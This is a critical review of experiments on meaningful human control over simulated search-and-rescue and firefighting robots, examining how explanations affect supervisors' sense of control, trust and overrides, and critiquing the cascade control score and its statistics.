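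People with better projection scores tended to feel more in control (a rank correlation of 0.42, p = 0.015). In a regression that also included gaming habits and whether people saw explanations, a projection score ten points higher was associated with a control rating 0.17 points higher. If better projection caused the feeling of control, the gain of about 14 points in projection should have raised control ratings by roughly 0.23. They did not rise, but groups this small could easily hide an effect of that size, and the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.45 to a rise of about 0.4. The correlation may also have another cause, such as some people paying more attention or finding the task easier. People who played computer games at least several times a week gave higher control ratings than the rest (3.44 against 2.96, p = 0.014), but gaming was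 not a significant predictor once the regression took projection into account.

### Why people may not have felt more in control

Some participants did not read everything. Zhang had made the robot faster and added victims because the task proved too easy in a pilot, and four people then said they sometimes missed information. One complained that the explanations were too far from the robot on the screen. Some skipped the counterfactual half of the explanations, but when Zhang showed it to the group again afterwards, 14 of the 17 thought it explained cause and effect better than the first half.

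The people without explanations may not have needed them either, because their screen displayed the ranking they had chosen and they could watch the robot act on it within minutes. One of them told Zhang they felt in control because they had found that the robot followed their ethical settings. An explanation might be more useful to a real supervisor who set the priorities days earlier, or whose robot works out of sight, because the connection between the priorities and the robot's actions would be much harder to see.

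Others felt that they lacked control and that no explanation could give it to them. Six participants said they did not feel they were taking part. "I could not override its choice of victim," one said. The experiment had no group that could override the robot, so it cannot show whether the delay weakened anyone's feeling of control or how much of this dissatisfaction it caused.

The questionnaire may also explain the null result. Only one of its five statements mentions control. The others cover whether the leader could keep an overview, felt responsible for the victims, was comfortable with the decisions and found that the robot's choices matched their own thinking. An explanation could raise some of these ratings and lower others, and the average would hide both changes. For example, a leader who learns that their ranking sent the robot past an injured woman may feel more responsible but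 much less comfortable.

The most promising result is that 13 of the 17 people who saw explanations agreed that these would help them set their values next time. The experiment did not test this, because participants had no second attempt. Such answers should not be taken at face value, given the earlier example of hospital doctors who trusted a system with a meaningless chart. Letting participants revise their ranking and run the rescue again would have shown whether explanations helped them get the outcomes they wanted, which matters more than whether they believed explanations would help.

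### Feeling in control and being in control

If the explanations had worked as Zhang hoped and the average rating had risen from 3.1 to 4, the leaders would still have been unable to stop the robot, so it is not obvious that the higher rating would have been an improvement.

One argument for explaining delayed effects is that people who feel in control supervise better. Pagliari and colleagues cite research linking the sense of agency to motivation, effort and closer attention to events that people regard as under their control. A leader who still felt involved might notice that the robot kept passing badly injured people because they were hard to reach, and change the ranking before the next mission. Pagliari and colleagues apply this reasoning even to illusions of control, which raise ethical questions that have to be weighed against the benefit of keeping the operator engaged.

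This argument only works if the supervisor can use the extra motivation, for example to revise the instructions or call off the next mission. In Zhang's experiment, leaders had the same options once the robot had started, no matter how motivated they were.

The opposing argument is that the feeling of control can mislead the supervisor, because it can rise even while actual control falls. In one game that Pagliari and colleagues describe, a computer ignored many of the player's commands because they were wrong, yet players performed better and felt more in control. A supervisor with a similar illusion might send a robot without a working override on a mission that needs one. An explanation of what the robot will do can also make the supervisor too confident that it will do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced software developers treat an AI agent's plan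 as a "faithful proxy" for its later behaviour. That was safe in Zhang's simulation, where the robot followed a fixed rule, but a real robot may find the corridor blocked and depart from its plan.

Making people feel more in control clearly helps only when they underestimate the control they have. Some of Zhang's participants may have done so, since their ranking determined the order of rescue even though they could do nothing once the rescue had begun. An accurate explanation would include both facts, but the study's explanation covered only the ranking's effect. It would have been more honest to add that the leader could no longer change the robot's choice.

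The omission also matters to whoever investigates a death afterwards. The log would include the robot's statement to the leader that it was acting on "your" values and would have saved someone else under a different ranking. An investigator could easily read this as proof that the leader knowingly chose who would be left behind. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that a person can remain responsible for a final decision while the system shapes the judgement behind it. In this case, the leader did not even make the final decision, but only ranked five general characteristics before knowing who the victims were.

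The leader influenced the result, and it would be wrong to excuse them entirely. But the tracing condition also requires that somebody understood what the system would do, so the timing of the explanation is crucial. If the leader sees it before confirming the ranking, they can still change their mind, and the log then records a fairly informed choice. If it first appears during the rescue, the log shows only that the leader understood the consequences once it was too late to prevent them.

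## Measuring meaningful human control

The leaders in Zhang's study could have felt entirely in control of a robot that they had no means of stopping, so researchers need a measure that does not rest on feelings alone to find out whether explanations give supervisors control. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed one in their triage study, dividing meaningful human control into three dimensions: how much control people experience, whether the team's behaviour complies with ethical guidelines, and whether it complies with the person's own moral values.

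In an office fire scenario, researchers would use a questionnaire to measure the supervisor's experienced control. They would use the log to check whether the team followed the guideline to evacuate first when nobody knows the source of the fire and the smoke is spreading fast. To check whether the team followed the supervisor's values, they would have to ask about those values beforehand. For instance, if a supervisor believed that a brigade should never risk a firefighter for someone who is unlikely to survive, researchers would check the log to see whether the team sent anyone in to rescue such a person.

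Compliance with the guidelines is only indirect evidence of control, because a robot programmed to follow them will do so even when its supervisor isn't paying attention, and a supervisor with full control can still make a bad decision. Verhagen and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for measures of what supervisors do and understand, and asked five experts for their opinions of those measures.

### Counting interventions

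One measure that Verhagen and colleagues put to the experts is based on signal detection theory, which describes how well someone picks out a signal from background noise. It applies to decisions that the robot kept because it classed them as not morally sensitive. The "signal" is a decision that the robot should have passed to the supervisor, who detects it by taking over the decision.

Two fires illustrate the four possible results. In the first, three people are in the office, the smoke is spreading fast and nobody has found the source, which gives the sensitivity score of 4.86 calculated earlier. In the second, one person is in the office, the smoke is spreading slowly and the source is known, which gives 2.20 + 0.31 − 2.22 = 0.29. The more autonomous of the two robots in the 2025 study would make both decisions itself. Suppose that the first decision really is morally sensitive and the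 second is not.

| | Supervisor takes the decision | Supervisor leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, fast smoke, unknown source | Hit | Miss |
| One person, slow smoke, known source | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Researchers can calculate two rates from these counts:

Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

True discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The hit rate is the share of the robot's mistakes that the supervisor caught, and the true discovery rate is the share of the supervisor's interventions that were necessary. If the robot keeps ten decisions and four are morally sensitive, a supervisor who takes over three of those four and three of the other six has a hit rate of 75% and a true discovery rate of 50%. A supervisor who takes over all ten has a hit rate of 100% and a true discovery rate of 40%, but leaves the robot no decisions to make.

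The log cannot show why a supervisor left a decision with the robot. One supervisor may not have noticed the decision, while another may have read the message, agreed with the robot and let it carry on. Counting both as misses makes sense if humans must make every moral decision themselves, as Verhagen and colleagues (2024) think they should. Anyone who thinks informed approval is also a form of control would want to separate the two cases.

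Someone also has to determine which decisions are morally sensitive. For their later experiment, Verhagen and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at a score of 4.2, where a regression on survey answers predicted that people would stop being comfortable with the robot deciding. They acknowledge that this choice is subjective. The correct answers also come from the robot's own formula, with a different cut-off. For this decision, the formula counts the victims but ignores their age and health. If a supervisor took over a low-scoring decision because the victim was frail, it would count as a false alarm, even though the formula might be wrong.

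### What five experts accepted and doubted

The experts were an engineer, a lawyer, a human-factors specialist and two computer scientists. All five had published on meaningful human control, four of them on how to put it into practice or measure it. They met online for about 90 minutes, and the researchers gave them six deliberately provocative statements to debate.

Two of the statements concerned the cascade approach, which Calvert and others had developed to score the tracing condition for automated cars. In its original form, an assessor rates four aspects on a six-point scale: the exertion of operational control, human involvement, the human's ability to understand and interact with the machine, and the human's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it. A low rating on one aspect limits the score for every aspect after it.

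| Statement | The experts' response |
|---|---|
| Only subjective measures can capture tracing | One expert thought that tests could measure an operator's understanding objectively, but only for a specific scenario |
| The cascade approach covers every aspect of tracing | Some thought it missed something, and most thought this depended on the context |
| A minimum cascade score should define sufficient tracing | All preferred to aim for the highest possible score |
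| If operators miss decisions because they are unaware of the moral sensitivity, the robot is not under meaningful human control | Most saw a low level of control, and all wanted to know why the operator was unaware |
| If operators are aware but miss decisions because they are overloaded, the robot is still under meaningful human control | All disagreed |
| The hit rate matters for meaningful human control, but the true discovery rate does not | Two experts said they agreed |

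The researchers transcribed the discussion and used reflexive thematic analysis, in which the analyst groups remarks into themes and treats their own interpretation as part of the result. They looked for remarks on existing measures and on the researchers' own ideas, and identified six themes. Because only one person did the coding and the data came from a single session, the themes are best read as informed opinions about proposals the researchers brought to the discussion. For example, support for the hit rate came from two people responding to a statement that already favoured it.

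Most of the experts found the cascade approach useful, partly because none of them knew of a better way to quantify tracing. But they wanted to see the score for each aspect, because combining the scores loses information. One expert also objected to the assumption that making a concept practical requires numbers.

The experts' rejection of a minimum score is harder to reconcile with the project's purpose. Verhagen and colleagues (2024) wanted a method to verify whether a way of working ensures meaningful human control before anyone adopts it. A score without a minimum can show that one robot is better than another, but not whether the better one is good enough for a fire brigade to use. The experts thought the ratings were too subjective to support a cut-off, which is a fair objection, but the brigade still has to decide whether to use the robot.

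The experts were also reluctant to infer control from results. "A system can be under meaningful human control and show very questionable outcomes," one said. They accepted that results over many situations could be indirect evidence. They also accepted that misses matter more than false alarms, because a supervisor who intervenes unnecessarily at least keeps responsibility.

Supervisors may miss the moral problem in a robot's decision for different reasons, which need different remedies. If a supervisor had too many messages to deal with, the designer should reduce their number. If the supervisor saw the decision but didn't recognise the moral problem, more training may help. If the screen gave the supervisor no means of recognising the problem, one expert thought the supervisor should not be held responsible, which raises the question of whether the designer should be. Verhagen and colleagues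 recommend interviewing supervisors after the task to tell these cases apart.

### From the discussion to a score

The proposed evaluation method keeps the four aspects of the cascade approach but adds tests and records of behaviour to the ratings. Questions during pauses in the simulation would measure how involved the supervisor is and how well they understand the robot. The hit rate and the true discovery rate would measure how well the supervisor interacts with it. An interview afterwards would cover moral responsibility and the reasons for any misses, and the researchers would check whether the team had followed firefighting guidelines.

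*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work, gives an example with two imaginary operators, one overloaded and one inexperienced. Both score 3 for operational control and 3 for involvement. The overloaded operator scores 4 for understanding the robot and 4 for understanding their moral responsibility, but 0 for interacting with the robot, so their final score is 0. The inexperienced operator scores 2 on each of these three measures, and their final score is 2. Someone who saw only the final scores would not know that the overloaded operator, despite scoring lower, has only one problem to fix.

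In the 2025 experiment, the score had five parts, because the researchers counted understanding the robot and interacting with it separately:

| Part | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| (a) Exertion of operational control | Average agreement with seven statements about the task, from 1 to 5 |
| (b) Involvement | Proportion of correct answers about the situation and the guidelines |
| (c) Understanding of the robot | Proportion of correct answers about what the robot had found and how it behaves |
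| (d) Interaction with the robot | Rate of correct behaviour in the log |
| (e) Understanding of one's moral responsibility | Average of two responsibility ratings, from 1 to 7 |

Parts (b) and (c) rely on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which involves pausing a task to ask questions, much as in Zhang's experiment. Verhagen and colleagues (2025) paused each task after five and ten minutes, each time asking four multiple-choice questions about the situation and four about the robot. A question about the situation might be how many victims the team had rescued, or what to do about three mildly injured people in a burning office when the smoke is spreading fast and the source is unknown. A question about the robot might be which victim it had found in office 9, or when it keeps a decision for itself.

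For part (d), correct behaviour depended on the robot. With the more autonomous robot, supervisors were supposed to take over decisions scoring from 4.2 to 5.0, leave lower-scoring ones with the robot, and never hand it a decision above 5.0. With the more cautious robot, which kept only decisions up to 3.5, every reallocation counted as an error. A supervisor who ignored the cautious robot and never reallocated anything would therefore get full marks for interacting with it. The rule also penalises unnecessary interventions, which two of the experts had considered harmless.

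The researchers rescaled each part to run from zero to one and combined them in steps:

Score = min(min(min(a, b), min(c, d)), e)

Here, min means the lowest of the values in the brackets. The order of the steps makes no difference to the result, so the formula reduces to

Score = min(a, b, c, d, e)

The score is simply the lowest of the five parts.

The 2024 proposal treated operational control differently. Researchers would have rated the control exerted by the human and by the robot, and used the higher rating, so a supervisor who did little while the robot worked well would not have lost points. In the 2025 version, part (a) covers only the supervisor, and a low questionnaire score can lower the whole result.

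### Letting the weakest part decide

In an invented example, a supervisor gets 0.70 for exertion of control, 0.60 for involvement, 0.45 for understanding the robot, 0.80 for interaction and 0.65 for understanding their responsibility. The score is 0.45, the lowest of the five results, whereas their average is 0.64.

The argument for using the lowest part's score is that control requires every part, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. A supervisor who understands the robot perfectly but never intervenes in time cannot prevent a bad decision. If interaction scored 0 and the other four parts scored 1, the average would be 0.80, but the cascade score would be 0. This fits the view that responsibility requires both knowledge and control.

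The drawback is that researchers could find no effect of explanations on the cascade score even if the explanations had substantially improved one of its parts. Suppose an explanation makes our supervisor much more aware of being responsible, raising part (e) from 0.65 to 0.90. The average rises from 0.64 to 0.69, but the cascade score stays at 0.45 because understanding the robot is still the weakest part. If the explanation had instead raised understanding from 0.45 to 0.75, the score would have risen only to 0.60, because involvement would then be the weakest part.

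Verhagen and colleagues (2025) report that the supervisor's understanding of the robot determined the score in about 39% of cases, more often than any other part. In those cases, an explanation could raise the score only by improving the supervisor's answers to questions about the robot, but those questions were a poor test of whether an explanation had helped. Six of the eleven questions in the appendix ask which victim the robot found in which office. Four ask when it keeps or hands over a decision, and the right answer is always that the predicted sensitivity is below or above the threshold. None asks which facts raised the robot's estimate or what might happen under each option, the topics the explanations covered.

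The formula also compares scores that do not mean the same thing. Guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a score of about 0.25, while picking the lowest answer on a rating scale gives zero. Whether 0.45 on a quiz is worse than 0.60 on a questionnaire depends on how hard the quiz was. Because each quiz part has eight questions per task, one unlucky answer lowers its score by 0.125, which can be enough to change which part is the weakest.

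### How the responsibility questions add up

For part (e), supervisors rated separately how morally responsible they held themselves and the robot for bad outcomes, such as losing victims or endangering firefighters. They used a scale from 1 (not responsible at all) to 7 (very responsible), and the researchers averaged the ratings.

To measure whether people understand their own responsibility, the researchers would have to reverse the answer about the robot, so that blaming the robot lowered the score. They do not report doing so, either in the description of the measure or in the appendix that lists every question, and Verhagen repeats the description in the dissertation without mentioning a reversal. It makes a large difference, as three imaginary supervisors show:

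| Responsibility ratings | Part (e), not reversed | Part (e), robot's rating reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Self 7, robot 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Self 1, robot 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Self 7, robot 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without reverse scoring, a supervisor who accepts full responsibility gets the same responsibility score as one who assigns it all to the robot. The overall score is the lowest component score, so neither could score above 0.50 overall. Only supervisors who held the robot responsible as well as themselves could score higher, although the researchers say that explanations should not encourage this.

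An unreversed average could also hide the effect the researchers hoped for. If an explanation led someone to change their ratings from 4 for both themselves and the robot to 6 for themselves and 2 for the robot, the average would still be 4. With the robot's rating reversed, part (e) would rise from 0.50 to 0.83. The researchers may have reversed the rating and left this out of the paper, but until they confirm it, readers can't be sure that part (e), or any total that depends on it, soundly measures whether people understood their responsibility. Reporting the two answers separately would avoid the problem.

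The same scoring problem could affect the seven statements behind part (a). Five describe a bad experience, such as time pressure, discomfort or difficulty keeping an overview, while the other two describe feeling responsible and making decisions that turned out well. Unless answers to the five negative statements were reversed, a supervisor who had the worst possible experience on all seven would score about 0.71 for control, and one who had the best would score 0.29. There is some sign that the researchers did reverse them here, because they attribute low scores to the demands of the task, which would otherwise make no sense. But even with correct scoring, none of the seven statements is about whether the supervisor felt in control of the robot.

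### Keeping the parts separate

In a later study of automated driving, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) took their approach from the firefighting work. They asked about control more directly and did not combine the answers into a single score. In a simulator, 24 drivers repeatedly overtook traffic on a country road in a car that partly steered itself. On every automated drive, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and gave no warning, so the car would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10, among other things, whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood its behaviour and whether they felt responsible.

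George and colleagues then compared the ratings with how people drove. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. A combined score might have hidden this link. The design also avoids having to decide which situations call for an intervention, because a car heading for a motorcyclist clearly does. However, the study did not test explanations, and its drivers were young people recruited around TU Delft. The researchers present the results only as preliminary evidence for their method.

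Measuring the parts of control separately raises the risk of finding a difference by chance, because a researcher who tests five parts runs five tests instead of one. Researchers who want to know which part an explanation improves would need to state in advance where they expect the improvement, or correct their statistics for the number of tests.

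## Firefighting with two simulated robots: 72 participants

In a 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, 72 people each supervised two simulated firefighting robots, one that passed most decisions to the human and one that made most of them itself. The researchers wrote down their predictions beforehand. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust or the control score, but people overrode the robots more often when the robots listed the possible consequences of each option. The researchers conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when they see such lists, but the overrides don't support a claim that strong.

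### The building and its four decisions

Each task took place in a building with 14 offices and a safe zone. Icons showed whether a victim was a man, a woman, an older man or an older woman, and colours showed whether the injuries were mild or critical. The robot went to the nearest unexplored office, put out fires, cleared debris and reported what it found. The robot and the participant had to get everyone out before the building collapsed. The countdown started at 150 simulated minutes, each lasting six seconds, so a task took at most 15 minutes.

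Above the robot's messages, the screen displayed the time left before collapse, the temperature, the number of victims, the speed of the smoke, the location of the fire source and the distance between a victim and that source. Participants knew the number of victims from the start in one task but not in the other. Four kinds of decision came up:

| Decision | When it came up | Facts the robot used to score it |
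|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | Four times, 20 simulated minutes apart | Victims, time to collapse, fire source |
| Extinguish first or evacuate first | When the robot found mildly injured people in a burning office | Number of victims, smoke speed, fire source |
| Send in firefighters to find the fire source | Once, after 30 simulated minutes | Victims, time to collapse, temperature |
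| Send in firefighters to rescue someone | When the robot found a critically injured victim | Time to collapse, temperature, distance to the fire source |

The last two decisions nominally put firefighters at risk. The temperature rose above a safety threshold when 50 minutes were left, and from then on it was safe to send in firefighters only if the robot had put out at least one of the large fires. But firefighters always turned back when conditions were too dangerous, so participants could not get them killed by wrongly sending them in.

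Every team rescued at least 82% of the victims, and most rescued all of them. Verhagen and colleagues designed the tasks to be forgiving so that large differences in success would not distort people's trust in the robots. As a result, the experiment could hardly show whether supervisors who intervened more saved more people.

### From people's ratings to a formula

To build the formulas for moral sensitivity, the researchers first asked Rotterdam firefighters to name the four most important facts for each kind of decision. The researchers then described two versions of each decision to 54 people, who rated its moral sensitivity from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). After each rating, they asked how the situation would have to change for the rating to be much higher or lower.

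This produced 1,153 data points, to which the researchers fitted one linear regression for each kind of decision. They dropped the duration of the fire, which did not help to predict the ratings. The formula for sending in a firefighter to rescue someone is

M = 6.47 − 0.050·R − 1.91·Tₗ − 0.48·Dₛ

where M is again the predicted sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building collapses. Tₗ is one if the temperature is below the safety threshold and zero if it is above. Dₛ is one if the victim is close to the fire source and zero if the distance is large.

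Suppose the robot finds a critically injured woman 40 minutes before the building is due to collapse. The temperature is above the threshold and she is far from the fire source, so both switches are zero:

M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47

In this situation, the cautious robot (cut-off 3.5) leaves the supervisor to decide whether a firefighter should go into the heat. The more autonomous robot (cut-off 5.0) decides by itself, but the supervisor should take the decision back according to the researchers' benchmark of 4.2.

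The same decision would have gone differently a little earlier or later:

| Minutes to collapse | Score | Cautious robot | More autonomous robot | What the supervisor of the more autonomous robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.97 | Hands it over | Keeps it | Leave it with the robot |
| 40 | 4.47 | Hands it over | Keeps it | Take it back |
| 20 | 5.47 | Hands it over | Hands it over | Decide |

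For a victim like this one, the score passes 4.2 about 45 minutes before collapse and 5.0 about 29 minutes before. The supervisor of the more autonomous robot is therefore supposed to take over rescue decisions that arise during those roughly 16 simulated minutes, or about a minute and a half of real time.

Some of the formulas' results are odd. With 100 minutes left, a temperature below the threshold and a large distance, the rescue formula gives −0.44, which is off the scale, so a decision about a critically injured person would count as having no moral sensitivity. Perhaps the ratings reflect how hard the choice is more than how much is at stake, since sending someone into a fairly safe building to save a life is an easy choice.

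The formula for sending in firefighters to find the fire source produces another strange result. This decision comes up with 120 minutes left, when the temperature is still close to the threshold. If the team knows there are several victims, the score is 4.44. If nobody knows how many people are inside, the score drops to 3.45, and both robots make the decision themselves. The lower score is reasonable as an average, because an unknown number may turn out to be zero. But a fire commander might well think that not knowing who is inside is a good reason for a human to decide.

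The follow-up question probably exaggerated some of the effects, because people asked what would have pushed their rating above 4 naturally name something that makes a big difference. Direct ratings can account for at most 432 (54 people times eight descriptions) of the 1,153 data points, so most of the data must have come from people imagining changes to the situation. In the published survey, the rescue descriptions always gave 30 minutes until collapse, so the effect of time in that formula rests entirely on imagined changes.

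Verhagen and colleagues say that they wanted reasonable, easily interpreted formulas for moral sensitivity, and that modelling it was not their main contribution. The formulas are good enough for comparing explanations, because all the participants had robots that used the same ones, but they are a weaker basis for deciding which overrides were correct.

### Three versions of the same message

Every participant saw a message describing the situation, the two options, who would decide and the predicted moral sensitivity. The baseline group saw only this message, which already explains quite a lot. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it tested what people gain from additional information.

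The second group also saw a chart of how much each feature of the situation contributed to the prediction. The researchers calculated these contributions with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which adapts the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members according to how much each one adds. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides among them the difference between this prediction and an average one.

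For a formula that simply adds up its terms, the calculation is easy if we treat the facts as independent of one another. Each fact contributes its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its present value and its average value. Suppose, to invent some averages, that rescue decisions come up 50 minutes before collapse on average, that the temperature is below the threshold in half of them and that the victim is near the fire source in half of them. The average prediction is then 2.775. For the woman in the earlier example, the contributions are:

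- Time to collapse: −0.050 × (40 − 50) = +0.500
- Temperature: −1.91 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.955
- Distance: −0.48 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.240

Adding these to the average gives 2.775 + 0.500 + 0.955 + 0.240 = 4.470, the robot's prediction. The chart would show the supervisor that the heat raised the score more than the shortage of time did, but not what might happen to the woman or the firefighter.

Instead of the chart, the third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. In the woman's case, these might be that a firefighter could save her but could also be injured, and that keeping the firefighter outside avoids that risk but she may die. The researchers, not the robots, worked out these consequences, writing them by hand before the study from their knowledge of the tasks. They also made the two kinds of picture look as similar as possible.

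### Participants and predictions

Each participant worked with both robots but saw only one of the three types of explanation, so the experiment had a three-by-two design. The researchers varied the order of the robots, the order of the two buildings and which robot was called Brutus and which Titus, and found no sign that any of this affected the results. A session took about an hour, including a tutorial and the questionnaires.

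The researchers recruited the participants at their university and through personal contacts. At least 68 of the 72 were under 35, and most had a master's degree. The three explanation groups were similar in age, gender, gaming experience, appetite for risk, willingness to trust technology and utilitarian attitudes. This makes it less likely that the groups behaved differently because of who was in them, but the participants were still not representative of fire commanders.

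Verhagen and colleagues report that they registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as something they had expected all along. They made eight predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Capacity trust is higher in the cautious robot | No difference detected (p = 0.34) |
| Capacity trust in the more autonomous robot is lower when it explains consequences | No difference detected |
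| Moral trust is higher in the cautious robot | Confirmed (p < 0.005) |
| Moral trust in the more autonomous robot is highest with no added information and lowest with consequences | No difference detected |
| When both robots explain consequences, people agree less with the more autonomous one | Partly confirmed: they agreed less with it whatever it explained |
| People agree less with the more autonomous robot when it explains consequences than when it does not | Partly confirmed: they overrode more, but did not report less agreement |
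| Control is higher over the cautious robot | Confirmed (p < 0.05) |
| Control is higher when the robot explains consequences | No difference detected (p = 0.17) |

The predictions about the robots' autonomy had more support than those about explanations. Among the latter, only the prediction about agreement had any support, and it came from participants' behavior rather than their statements.

### Trust in robots that behaved well

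To measure trust, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 7 how well 16 words or phrases described the robot. Half, such as "capable" and "reliable", concerned capacity trust, and the other half, such as "sincere" and "has integrity", concerned moral trust. Participants could also answer that a word or phrase did not fit.

Neither kind of trust differed detectably between the explanation groups (p = 0.25 for capacity trust and p = 0.26 for moral trust). The researchers suggest that a robot's behaviour matters more to trust than additional explanations do. The high ratings are consistent with this. Capacity trust averaged 5.92 for the cautious robot and 5.65 for the more autonomous one, while moral trust averaged 5.81 and 5.44. Both robots followed the firefighting guidelines as far as possible and helped get nearly everyone out, so people had little reason to distrust either.

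The experiment was therefore also a poor test of trust calibration. An explanation that helps people calibrate their trust should raise it in a good robot and lower it in a bad one, but the experiment had no bad robot. Verhagen and colleagues speculate that explanations made people more critical and their trust more appropriate. The ratings provide no evidence for this, because trust did not change and nobody established how much trust the robots deserved.

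The difference in moral trust between the robots was small, at 0.37 points on the scale. The robots differed only in the score at which they handed over a decision, so people seem to have had slightly less moral trust in the robot that made more decisions itself. When asked, only 38 of the 72 participants said they had noticed a difference between the robots. The others may have reacted to something they couldn't describe, or the effect may have come mainly from those who noticed. The paper does not report the two groups' ratings separately.

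Many participants missed the difference, even though the cautious robot passed 71% of its moral decisions to the human and the other robot only 19%. The two buildings also differed, which may have made the robots harder to compare. Even so, a supervisor who misses a difference this large does not understand very well how decisions are divided between human and robot.

Of the 38 who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. The researchers take this as support for their conclusion that people prefer more involvement to more robot autonomy. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would still occur about 8% of the time. Better evidence for the conclusion is that participants said they agreed more with how the cautious robot divided the work, and they overrode that robot less.

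### A small difference in control

The control score, which Verhagen and colleagues developed from their 2024 discussion with experts, is the lowest of five component scores. It averaged 50.58% with the cautious robot and 46.90% with the more autonomous one. This 3.68-point gap is about a third of the typical spread between participants.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers scored interaction with the robot, since supervisors of the cautious robot got the full score just for accepting every allocation. Interaction was the weakest component in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1% with the cautious one.

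The cautious robot's higher score partly reflects an easier job, and people did not necessarily become better supervisors when they had more decisions to make. The easier job can fairly be seen as a real advantage of the cautious robot, because a good design shouldn't depend on the supervisor catching the robot's mistakes. With the cautious robot, the weakest component was more often the questionnaire on operational control (26% of cases against 12%), which covers time pressure and the difficulty of keeping an overview.

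Consequence explanations may have involved a similar trade-off. Interaction with the robot was the weakest component in 4% of cases when people saw consequences, compared with 10% when they saw feature contributions and 16% when they saw no added information. Operational control was the weakest in 24% of cases when people saw consequences, compared with about 17% and 16% in the other two conditions, respectively. If people intervened more appropriately but felt more pressed for time, a score based on the lowest component could stay the same. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and a few more or fewer cases would change them noticeably.

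### When people overrode the robots

Explanations had their clearest effect on how often participants intervened. From the log, the researchers calculated the share of each robot's allocations that each participant left alone, then ranked all 144 results from lowest to highest. Participants who saw consequences intervened most often, with an average rank of 59, compared with 78 for those who saw feature contributions and 80 for those who saw no added information. Both differences from the consequence group were statistically significant. The chart of feature contributions barely changed how often people intervened.

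A second analysis compared individual decisions and showed that people who saw consequences took more decisions away from the robot rather than handing more to it. The association between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). The published statistics imply that this test covered about 1,900 decisions. It treated them as independent, although only 72 people made them.

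Most of the additional overrides seem to have come at high moral sensitivity. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took over more often once the sensitivity score passed 4.1. The rate stayed flat in the other two groups, which saw either the score alone or the score and a chart of how it came about. If that pattern is real, people in those two groups were no more likely to take over when the score was high.

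This is the study's best evidence that consequence explanations are useful, since they apparently led people to intervene when they should have, according to the benchmark. But it comes from an exploratory chart in which each percentage is based on about 25 decisions on average, and sometimes on only 12. The kind of decision also changes along the scale. For example, rescue decisions get very low scores in a cool building and high scores in a hot building close to collapse. People may have reacted to the prospect of sending a firefighter into the heat, regardless of the robot's score.

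Even with this increase, participants missed most of the interventions the researchers wanted. Across all three groups, they took back an average of 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot should have handed over by the 4.2 benchmark. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so participants must have varied widely. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to act on their responsibility, and they recommend robots that hand over more decisions.

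In interviews, participants who had not intervened mostly said that the robot seemed competent, predictable and ethical, and they were largely right. It followed the guidelines, so letting it make a decision with a score of 4.5 rarely led to disaster. Participants may therefore have left some decisions to the robot out of informed approval rather than inattention, but the two look the same in the log.

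### Whether people took on more responsibility

The paper concludes that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when the robot explains potential consequences. The obvious evidence would be that these people rated themselves as more morally responsible for bad outcomes. The researchers asked for this rating after each task, but they used it only as part of the control score and don't report comparing it between explanation groups.

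They base their argument instead on the overrides and on interviews with 22 participants. They argue that a list of consequences reminds people of their forward-looking responsibility, the duty to act now so that things turn out well later. People also learn from the list what may happen and why it matters morally, which is part of what they need to know to be responsible for a decision. In their view, a supervisor who reads that a firefighter could be injured recognises that somebody has to answer for that risk and decides that it should be a human.

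The interviews fit this account only loosely. The researchers counted the reasons people gave for taking over decisions:

| Reason for taking over | No added information | Feature contributions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and safety | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The robot's capability and alignment | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Human control and responsibility | 0 | 4 | 5 |

People who saw consequences mentioned control and responsibility five times, and people who saw the chart mentioned them four times. This difference is too small to show that consequences make people feel more responsible than the chart does. If talk of responsibility explained the overrides, the chart should have increased overrides too, but it did not. Both kinds of added information may have encouraged people to think about their role, but there were too few mentions to establish this.

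The paper also quotes a participant in that group who took over a decision because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". This is a view about moral responsibility, but it refers to the sensitivity score, which all three groups could see, rather than to the possible consequences for a victim or a firefighter.

A simpler possibility is that a list of harms makes people cautious. Anyone who reads that iron may fall and block the exit, or that the fire may spread, is likely to feel uneasy about letting a program carry on, and might take over without having thought about who would be to blame if something went wrong. The increase at high sensitivity doesn't rule this out, because the most sensitive decisions often involve the most frightening harms.

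The practical usefulness of the added information could also explain the result. People who know the likely consequences of each option have a basis for deciding, so they can take over more easily. One participant who received no added information said, "I did not understand how the sensitivity was calculated". Someone in that position may feel as responsible as anyone else but see no advantage in replacing the robot's judgement with a guess.

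Under meaningful human control, the supervisor is supposed to answer for the robot's decisions as well as their own. On that view, someone who lets the robot send in a firefighter is responsible for what follows, just like someone who takes over and sends the firefighter in. This weakens a defense that Verhagen and colleagues could give of their wording, that people who take over a decision take on the responsibility for it, whatever they feel. The defense is true in everyday terms, and it would make overrides evidence of taking on responsibility, but under meaningful human control the supervisor was already responsible.

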